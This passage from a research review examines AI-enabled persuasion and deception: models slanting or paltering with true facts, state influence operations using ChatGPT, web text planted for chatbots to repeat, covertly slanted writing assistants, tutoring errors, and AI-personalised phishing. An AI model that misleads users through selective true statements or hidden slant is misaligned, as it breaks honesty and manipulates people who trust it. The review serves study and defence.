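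Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Giving a model a goal raised its average score by 0.15 to 0.30. All 12 model set-ups, including several based on open-weight models, slanted their wording this way. The scores don't measure how much the wording would change readers' decisions.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence on how an AI assistant's statements affect the choices of people who consult it in a marketplace. Before the model was trained on human ratings, its paltering (misleading people with true statements) and its unverified claims did about equal harm to those choices. After the training, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, making it the most damaging technique measured. A common method of making chatbots more helpful may therefore worsen a problem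 that checking individual claims cannot catch.

An accuracy rule thus limits this kind of persuasion without preventing it. A stricter rule would cover the conclusion as well as each claim, so a model could not use true facts to argue for a false theory. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved as if it followed such a rule. But someone has to decide which conclusions are false, and that is not always clear. The automatic check rated about 2 percent of the participants' theories as true and left about 7 percent undecided.

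## State-linked influence campaigns that used chatbots

Researchers supply the audience in persuasion experiments, but a government that wants to sway foreign opinion has to find one, usually while hiding who it is. An organised campaign of this kind is called an influence operation. OpenAI exposed 30 of them in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's reports contain much evidence on what the operators published, less on how many people they reached, and almost none on whether anyone's opinion changed.

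OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message spreads, not whether people believe it. An operation in Category 1 stays on one platform and finds no audience beyond its own accounts. In Category 4, established media pick up its message, and in Category 5, politicians or celebrities repeat it.

### A Russian-run research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees were real people who did research in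 good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. They produced much of what the centre published.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to unnamed superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group controlled the centre, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In one recording that the group spread, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

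The operation's widest reach came from a hoax in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement around the Second World War, and many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish news report followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the first it had rated that high.

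The rating is weak evidence of the power of AI text. The hoax relied on a fake email address and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, and a short email to a school doesn't require a language model. The politician's response also doesn't show that anyone thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

ChatGPT helped expose the operation. The operators used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but they described what they had done in their reports. OpenAI compared these reports with news stories, fact-checks and official denials, and found that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught".

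### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operation depended more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI searched online for the invented names, which appeared in the drafts and emails, and found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

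The British site Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 of the articles under four of the names, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. Another of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but in a section where anyone can publish without review. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is a poor measure of readership because most followers of a page never see a given article.

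The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but the comments attracted few views, likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The operators and the model were the same, so the difference probably came from distribution. The outlets already had readers and some credibility, which the fake accounts lacked. Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at OpenAI, had told Michigan Public (2024) two years earlier that AI increases output and improves translation but does not solve the problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way.

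The articles may still have got past editors because they were written in good English. Linvill believes an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such authentic-sounding text a few years earlier. If so, the model saved the operators time and also gave them access to outlets that would otherwise have turned them down.

### Comments on American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China. The operators of one group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", likely worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted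 these on X with links to real news stories. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. One operator called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. A connected set of X accounts falsely claimed that hackers had taken their ChatGPT data, though ChatGPT doesn't appear to have written those posts. OpenAI placed this activity in Category 1 and also found no meaningful reach for the data centre campaign.

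American opinion turned against data centres that year. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. Posts with almost no engagement are a poor explanation for a change of that size, and Axios describes the domestic opposition as very real. OpenAI has an interest in linking such opposition to China because it needs data centres and was a target of the false claims about stolen data. Its finding that the campaign achieved almost nothing is more believable because it runs against that interest.

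### DCWeekly before and after a language model

Company reports rarely show what an operation would have achieved without AI. The best evidence on this comes from DCWeekly, a website in a Russian campaign against Ukraine that posed as an American news outlet and used made-up journalists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after it adopted AI because the switch happened almost overnight.

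Until September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, its operators used GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media, with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One note named GPT-3 as the author, and others described the requested tone, such as cynicism about NATO.

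The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before. Including the two months just before the change, when output had dropped, would have made the increase look even larger. The researchers also used regression discontinuity analysis, which estimates the trend on each side of a cut-off date and measures the jump between them, and found a statistically significant jump in weekly output. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, and the researchers can't rule this out with data from only one site.

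The site's subjects also changed. Software scored how clearly each article mentioned a subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine, a check on whether the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 might have caused them.

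Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics widened. They used software to estimate the share p of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the topics become more mixed. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this measures variety within articles rather than across the site, since 28 articles on 28 separate topics would average zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

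To test persuasiveness, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and randomly assigned 880 Americans to read from one set or the other. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers of the two sets rated the website about equally credible, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. People had written the articles that DCWeekly used to copy, so these results fit the earlier experiment in which GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the original.

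The model therefore seems to have increased the number of articles the site published, with little or no loss in how persuasive each one was. The study did not measure how many people chose to read those articles. DCWeekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to visitors who followed links to such stories.

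### Text planted for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can also write for chatbots. Text on the web can reach a model through its training data or through a search the chatbot runs while answering a question. The Pravda network is suspected of exploiting this. Its websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few human visitors. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The group suggested that the network's intended audience might be AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

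Two audits from 2025 give conflicting evidence on whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then with a question that assumed it was true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33 percent of 450 answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation. About 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, and most of those answers warned that the claims were unverified or disputed.

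Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent may come from the questions, since a chatbot asked to write a misleading article can repeat a claim without having absorbed it from planted text. The audits' citation rates are closer. In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers, or about 12 percent, linked to the network's articles, while 8 percent of answers in the other audit referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Huo also found that AI search summaries handled foreign propaganda worse than chatbots did, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on the product.

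Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. Planting can still do harm, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that no journalist has yet examined. Its reach is limited, though, since few people ask about a claim they have never heard. Neither audit shows that planting caused the answers, as the same claims circulated elsewhere. A researcher could test whether planting has this effect by asking chatbots about a new, harmless fiction before and after publishing it on several sites.

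### Cheaper old methods or a new threat

OpenAI said its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. An earlier case supports this view, since Russian operatives ran a fake independent news outlet with a similar design in 2020. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's people, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the institute's academic work appeared to be copied. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT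 accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the effort at the low end of Category 3.

| Activity | What ChatGPT mainly wrote | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian research centre | Reports to superiors | 5 |
| Iranian journalists' articles | Polished articles, emails to editors | 4 |
| Burke Institute | Social media posts | 3 (low end) |
| Iranian operators' comments | Short comments | 2 |
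| Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |

An operation's reach did not depend on how much of its public text the model wrote. The operation with the widest reach used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, and the ones that relied on it for comments had almost no reach. Five cases are weak evidence on their own, but Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across all 30 operations, where those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

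Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect this to change. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, describes a swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a common goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older bot accounts were often easy to spot because they posted identical messages, but members of a swarm could each write differently, spend months becoming part of a community and test which arguments work. The researchers see false consensus as the main danger, since people judge what is normal or reasonable partly by how many others seem to agree. Swarms could also mislead officials by submitting large numbers of comments on proposed rules.

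Parts of such a system already exist. WDBO reports that Anthropic found groups running hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people and amplified the same political view over a week. One of the Chinese operators' reports on Facebook described building trustworthy personas with daily lives, having them interact, and keeping backup accounts in case the platform closed some. The AI comments in the undisclosed Reddit experiment persuaded people, but a researcher checked each one.

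Nobody has documented a swarm that gained a large following and changed opinion without people steering it. Supporters of the swarm theory can answer that a successful swarm would be hard to notice, which is true but would also excuse a complete lack of evidence. The disagreement is about whether AI personas can build their own audiences over time. If they can, the pattern in OpenAI's cases will stop holding, but if new accounts keep struggling to get attention, a thousand well-written personas may do no better than the Iranian comments. The evidence so far favours the view that current operations use AI to make old methods cheaper, while swarms remain a plausible forecast.

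DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of conventional influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Laboratory evidence that chatbots can persuade people does not resolve this uncertainty, because most targets of these campaigns saw a comment, an article or a rumour and never talked with a chatbot.

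### What account bans achieve

AI companies respond to influence operations mainly by closing the accounts. They can sometimes act earlier than social media platforms, which see a campaign only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic says it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built". Companies can also publish a report to warn editors about a false byline or tell a research centre's employees who they really work for, which a ban alone can't do.

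But bans seldom stop operators, though they do cause delays and the loss of accounts. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that returned to ChatGPT after the company had disrupted it the previous August. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after exposure and also used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same actor on their own service. After DCWeekly was exposed, its operators quickly set up several similar sites.

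Companies can close only the accounts they detect, and they cannot read prompts sent to open-weight models running on local computers. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that a Chinese strategy for online influence emphasised such models. This limited view also restricts what the companies' reports can prove. The 30 operations are those that used ChatGPT and that OpenAI caught, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable it found rather than as typical misuse. The operators who wrote their progress reports in ChatGPT may have been unusually careless, and the companies' reports do not show whether more careful groups succeed more often.

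## Students who learn and write with chatbots

A chatbot that helps with schoolwork already has an audience, which influence operations struggle to find. A student who asks it to explain an unfamiliar topic will have difficulty checking the answer. Chatbots can mislead students by making mistakes, and writing assistants can also shift students' opinions by suggesting what to write. Much of the evidence comes from university students or adults recruited online, and less comes from school pupils.

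### Mistakes that learners miss

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook or search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each reply. They still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who saw errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none.

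Some learners may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but the fall in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Learners were scored during practice, while they could use the faulty chatbot, so the scores don't show how long the misunderstandings lasted.

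Participants who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't much help someone who knows almost nothing about the subject. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were also better at rejecting misleading advice.

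In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve maths problems, with feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems, and the researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. Feedback that was wrong half the time produced no significant gain. Students have even less reason to suspect a chatbot that is usually right, so this result offers little reassurance about ordinary use. The tests were also short, with two questions per lesson.

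A chatbot can also err by missing a student's mistake. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Gemini followed their screens and talked to them. The researchers classified 1,170 of its replies in classrooms. The child had made a mistake in 555 cases, and Gemini missed it in 371 of them, about two thirds. In a small pilot, it had missed only 8 of 45. Gemini might, for example, tell a child that the blocks were in the right place when they were not. Such a reply confirms a misunderstanding the child already has, which makes it especially hard for the child to catch.

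Students do not always accept what a chatbot tells them, though. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations about quiz questions. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly 46 times, more often than they followed an incorrect one. In another 66 conversations, they followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. The researchers conclude that these students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. However, the students may have followed few incorrect suggestions because ChatGPT seldom made them, rather than because the students were good at noticing errors.

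### How students rate AI and human feedback

Students often rate AI feedback as highly as a teacher's when they do not know the source. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university students found feedback that staff had written with AI help no less useful than other feedback. Interviewed students generally could not tell the two apart, but they still wanted a person to oversee the feedback. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students correctly identified whether feedback on computer science work came from a large model or a person only 51 percent of the time. Students in a writing course were right every time, probably because the instructor's comments were personal and the AI's were formulaic.

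Students tend to rate AI feedback lower when they know its source, as they did in an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues described in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026). *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites a study in which 73 percent of participants preferred a message labeled as a teacher's. It also cites studies in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's or split evenly between the two, so the preference for teachers is common but not universal.

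Students' guesses about who wrote their feedback are harder to interpret. They rate feedback more highly when they think a person wrote it, but they also tend to assume that good feedback came from an expert, so the rating may lead to the guess instead of the other way around. Either way, the rating does not depend on whether the feedback is correct.

### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

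*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change its user's opinion. The researchers asked 1,506 American adults from Prolific, not pupils, to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. For one of these two groups, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad.

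Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On average, the assistants shifted the essays by 0.5 standard deviations.

The writers' own views moved less. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted views by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. The survey took place in the same session, so it did not measure whether the change lasted.

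Laziness explains only part of the effect on the essays. People who finished in less than 160 seconds followed the assistant most, but the essays of those who took four to six minutes still shifted toward its view by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Few noticed its slant. Only 10 percent of people who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

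Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Mor Naaman from the 2023 study, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on topics such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a slanted assistant moved their views almost half a point towards its side on a scale from 1 to 5. The views of people who accepted none of its suggestions also moved. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's views weeks in advance. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the assistant had more effect than a fixed list of arguments. Reading new arguments therefore does not seem to account for the whole change. Like the 2023 experiment,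 both took place online rather than in classrooms.

The researchers told some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but both groups' views still shifted. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American for *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a reason. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They then reworded these ideas in their own tone and connected them to their own experience. A warned writer who looks for objectionable claims may find none, because the slant lies in what the assistant leaves out. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this explanation is tentative.

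The shifts are much larger than in the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, where the chatbot could try to persuade only when a suitable subject came up. An essay question sets the subject in advance, and the suggestions appear while the writer is deciding what to say. But the 2023 experiment used a deliberately strong slant, and 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant with a mild, accidental slant would probably have a smaller effect on a student's views.

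### Tutors that improved learning

Chatbots can also help students learn, but much depends on how the chatbots work. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which Turkish high school students practised maths with or without ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test without it. Many had probably relied on ChatGPT instead of working through the problems themselves. A third group used a version that gave hints but not answers, and did even better on the practice problems.

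Instructors who designed their own tools got better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly assigned classes to start using their instructor's AI tools either immediately or at least a term later. Many of the tools prompted students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Others set practice questions or played a client or manager. The researchers compared each class's results with its own past results and with those of classes still waiting for the tools. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

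The researchers excluded ten class-terms because students might have used AI in the assessments. The exclusion was sensible, but they had not planned it in advance. The instructors had also volunteered and had just rethought part of their course, so some of the gain may come from the instructors' extra attention rather than from the chatbots.

Gains among younger pupils have been smaller. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The tutor coached pupils instead of giving answers, and maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a study of more than 6,000 middle-school pupils by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, found marginal gains, mainly when pupils had to master one exercise before moving on and the AI helped them with their mistakes. Pupils with AI worked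 more slowly but more accurately. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant effect on performance in a university marketing course.

The designers dealt with errors in several ways:

- **Testing before use.** The 19-university trial required instructors to test their tools carefully before students saw them. One instructor withdrew a tool because its answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to improve it.
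- **A person who checks every message.** In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils at five British secondary schools took part in a trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. Human tutors read each of its messages before the pupil did, and approved 76.4 percent with little or no editing. A review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Pupils who had this supervised help did better on the next topic than pupils with human tutors alone.
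- **Repeated answers.** KQED describes a 2024 study that had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer. The error rate fell from 25 percent to zero in basic algebra, but only from 29 to 13 percent in statistics. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

LearnLM's low error rate does not mean that every tutor could work without supervision. In the Scratch lessons, Gemini overlooked children's mistakes, and a count of false statements would miss many such cases.

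### What schools can do

Schools can teach pupils to question a chatbot's answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. It explained how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging and improving the models' answers. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the questions suggested for them to ask left out important information. When pupils used one of these, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, and the others 28 percent. The workshop group's final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3 for the others.

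Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The pupils also had the chatbot throughout, so their scores do not measure what they had learned. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A single lesson may change how pupils use a chatbot without teaching them to recognise a wrong answer.

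Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo that their maths tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes. These pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step, against 0.75) but made about as many errors as the rest. The tutor's hints were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether the warning helps pupils catch a false one. Changing the chatbot's replies may work better than a warning. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies helped learners spot faulty logic. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning.

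Teachers can also choose when students use a chatbot. Tiffany Li, who led the planted-error study, suggests waiting until they have learned the basics, which follows from her finding about beginners. But in an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students, those who could use an AI tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on an exam than those who first had to read on their own. Overall, the tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 standard deviations. The two results are compatible if early help benefits students when the tutor is accurate but harms them when it makes errors. The form of help also matters for beginners. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners with little prior knowledge corrected 64 percent of their errors when a tutor asked them step-by-step questions, while adding personalised explanations to generic ones had no detectable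 benefit.

The Turkish experiment is a strong reason to test students without AI, because a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that ChatGPT had helped. Supervised exams avoid this problem and do not rely on software to guess who wrote a text, but they suit some subjects better than others and leave little time for research or redrafting.

*Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) collects ideas for written coursework. Teachers can have students write short pieces in class, hand in long essays in weekly stages, or submit their own draft beside an AI-corrected version with comments on the AI's mistakes. The last of these gives students practice at the checking that most participants in the planted-error study failed to do. The paper also suggests setting essays on news too recent for a model's training data, but this is less useful now that chatbots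 can search the web. Its examples come from teachers rather than trials, so nobody yet knows which of these assignments improve learning.

Staged work could also limit the influence of slanted suggestions if students first write their own notes without an assistant. Naaman himself turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. His experiments did not test this habit, but a school could easily do so by having half of a class write down their position before opening the assistant.

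## Deceptive messages and wrong advice in manufacturing

Outsiders can use humanlike text in emails to pose as a manufacturer's suppliers, customers or managers, often to redirect a payment. Inside the plant, chatbots answer technicians' questions about machines and safety rules. The people who read this text often know too little to spot a mistake, which in a factory can cost millions or injure someone. Most experiments on deceptive emails took place at universities, and there is little direct evidence on factory chatbots.

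### How payment fraud works

In business email compromise, a fraudster impersonates a trusted person or company by email, and the victim pays money into the fraudster's account. Eftsure's *Inside 5 global BEC scams targeting manufacturing supply chains* argues that global supply chains, frequent large payments and numerous outside suppliers make manufacturers especially vulnerable. This is plausible, although Eftsure sells protection against such fraud. A manufacturer may buy from hundreds of suppliers, and every year some of them change banks, so a clerk who receives new account details has little reason to find them odd.

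中央社's *供應商說要換收款帳戶？* (2026), a press release from the Taiwanese email and hosting company Cloudmax, describes a case from April 2026. A commodity trading company in Singapore received new bank details in an email that seemed to come from a supplier. The sender's domain differed from the real one only in the order of two letters. The company sent $6.6 million the next day and discovered the fraud when the real supplier said it had never changed banks. Police later recovered the money.

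Ordinary approval procedures often miss this kind of fraud. The purchasing department confirms the invoice, a manager approves the amount and the finance department sends the money. They may all do their jobs correctly, but they rely on an account number that came from the fraudster.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. In Britain, invoice and mandate scams, in which criminals redirect a genuine payment, cost £41.3 million that year. Businesses and other non-personal account holders lost £28 million of this, according to Salvador's *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (2026). AsiaOne's *Business email scam loss surges to over $63m* (2026) reports at least 414 cases in Singapore between January and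 early December 2026. Abtron Electric and Automation, a small company in Ontario, lost $36,000, according to Foran's *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam* (2026). The national figures cover all industries, so they do not show how much manufacturers lose.

### Whether AI wrote the messages

Only 135 of the American complaints about business email compromise, about 0.5 percent, mentioned AI. They involved losses of $30.3 million, about 1 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims can report only what they noticed, and most readers can't recognise AI text. Victims of investment fraud mentioned AI in 6 percent of complaints, perhaps because those scams often use fake videos of celebrities, which are easier to recognise afterwards than an AI-written email. But some of the 135 complaints may not involve AI text, because fraudsters also use cloned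 voices to request payments.

It is hard to infer much about AI from trends in losses either, because bank checks, police work and victims' willingness to report all affect the totals. Salvador reports that British losses from non-personal accounts fell by 13 percent in 2025, when AI writing tools were already cheap and common. In the United States, losses to business email compromise among people aged 60 and over rose by 48 percent that year.

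A well-documented industrial case also leaves the question open. Orion (2024), which makes carbon black for tyres and inks, reported in its accounts that criminals had tricked an employee into making several wire transfers. The company discovered the fraud on 10 August 2024. It lost $59.2 million in unrecovered transfers and spent $1.5 million on investigations. After tax relief of $18.2 million, the fraud cost $42.5 million, which turned a quarterly profit of about $22 million into a loss of $20.2 million.

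Eftsure calls this business email compromise, but Orion's account of the fraud mentions neither email nor AI, and a spokesperson declined to give The Record details. SCI Engineered Materials (2026), another manufacturer, reported losing $898,325 in an "imposter scam" but did not explain how the impostor made contact. Both cases show how much a manufacturer can lose to deception, but neither is evidence that AI text was responsible.

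### Experiments with phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, received phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on about 7,700 people at one university, as part of its security training. Both studies measured how many people clicked a link.

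| Study | Type of email | Emails delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | about 25 | 12% |
| | By human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI, with human corrections | about 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
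| | Personalised by people | 99 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues report 10.0 percent for the emails personalised by AI, because they divide by the number sent rather than the number delivered.)

The 2024 study was too small to show that AI matched the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way. The gap between AI and ordinary phishing is too large to be chance, but the AI emails were also far more personal. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study and reports the same click rates from 101 participants, so it is not a second test.

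The larger study separates the effect of AI writing from that of personalisation. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, but personalising them with AI nearly tripled the click rate. Personalised emails worked better when people wrote them, but writing 100 took almost 12 hours. The AI emails cost less than three cents each and produced 330 clicks, compared with 24 for the human-written ones. AI therefore helps fraudsters mainly by making personalised messages cheap enough to send to thousands of people.

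In the political experiments, by contrast, personalisation hardly mattered. A good argument about tax can work on almost anyone, but an email about an invoice has to look relevant to the person who receives it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing samples. Among the 35 AI emails, those that were more personal (correlation −0.49) or had more credible senders (−0.44) were rated less suspicious. These are ratings rather than clicks, and the correlations do not prove that personalisation lowered suspicion.

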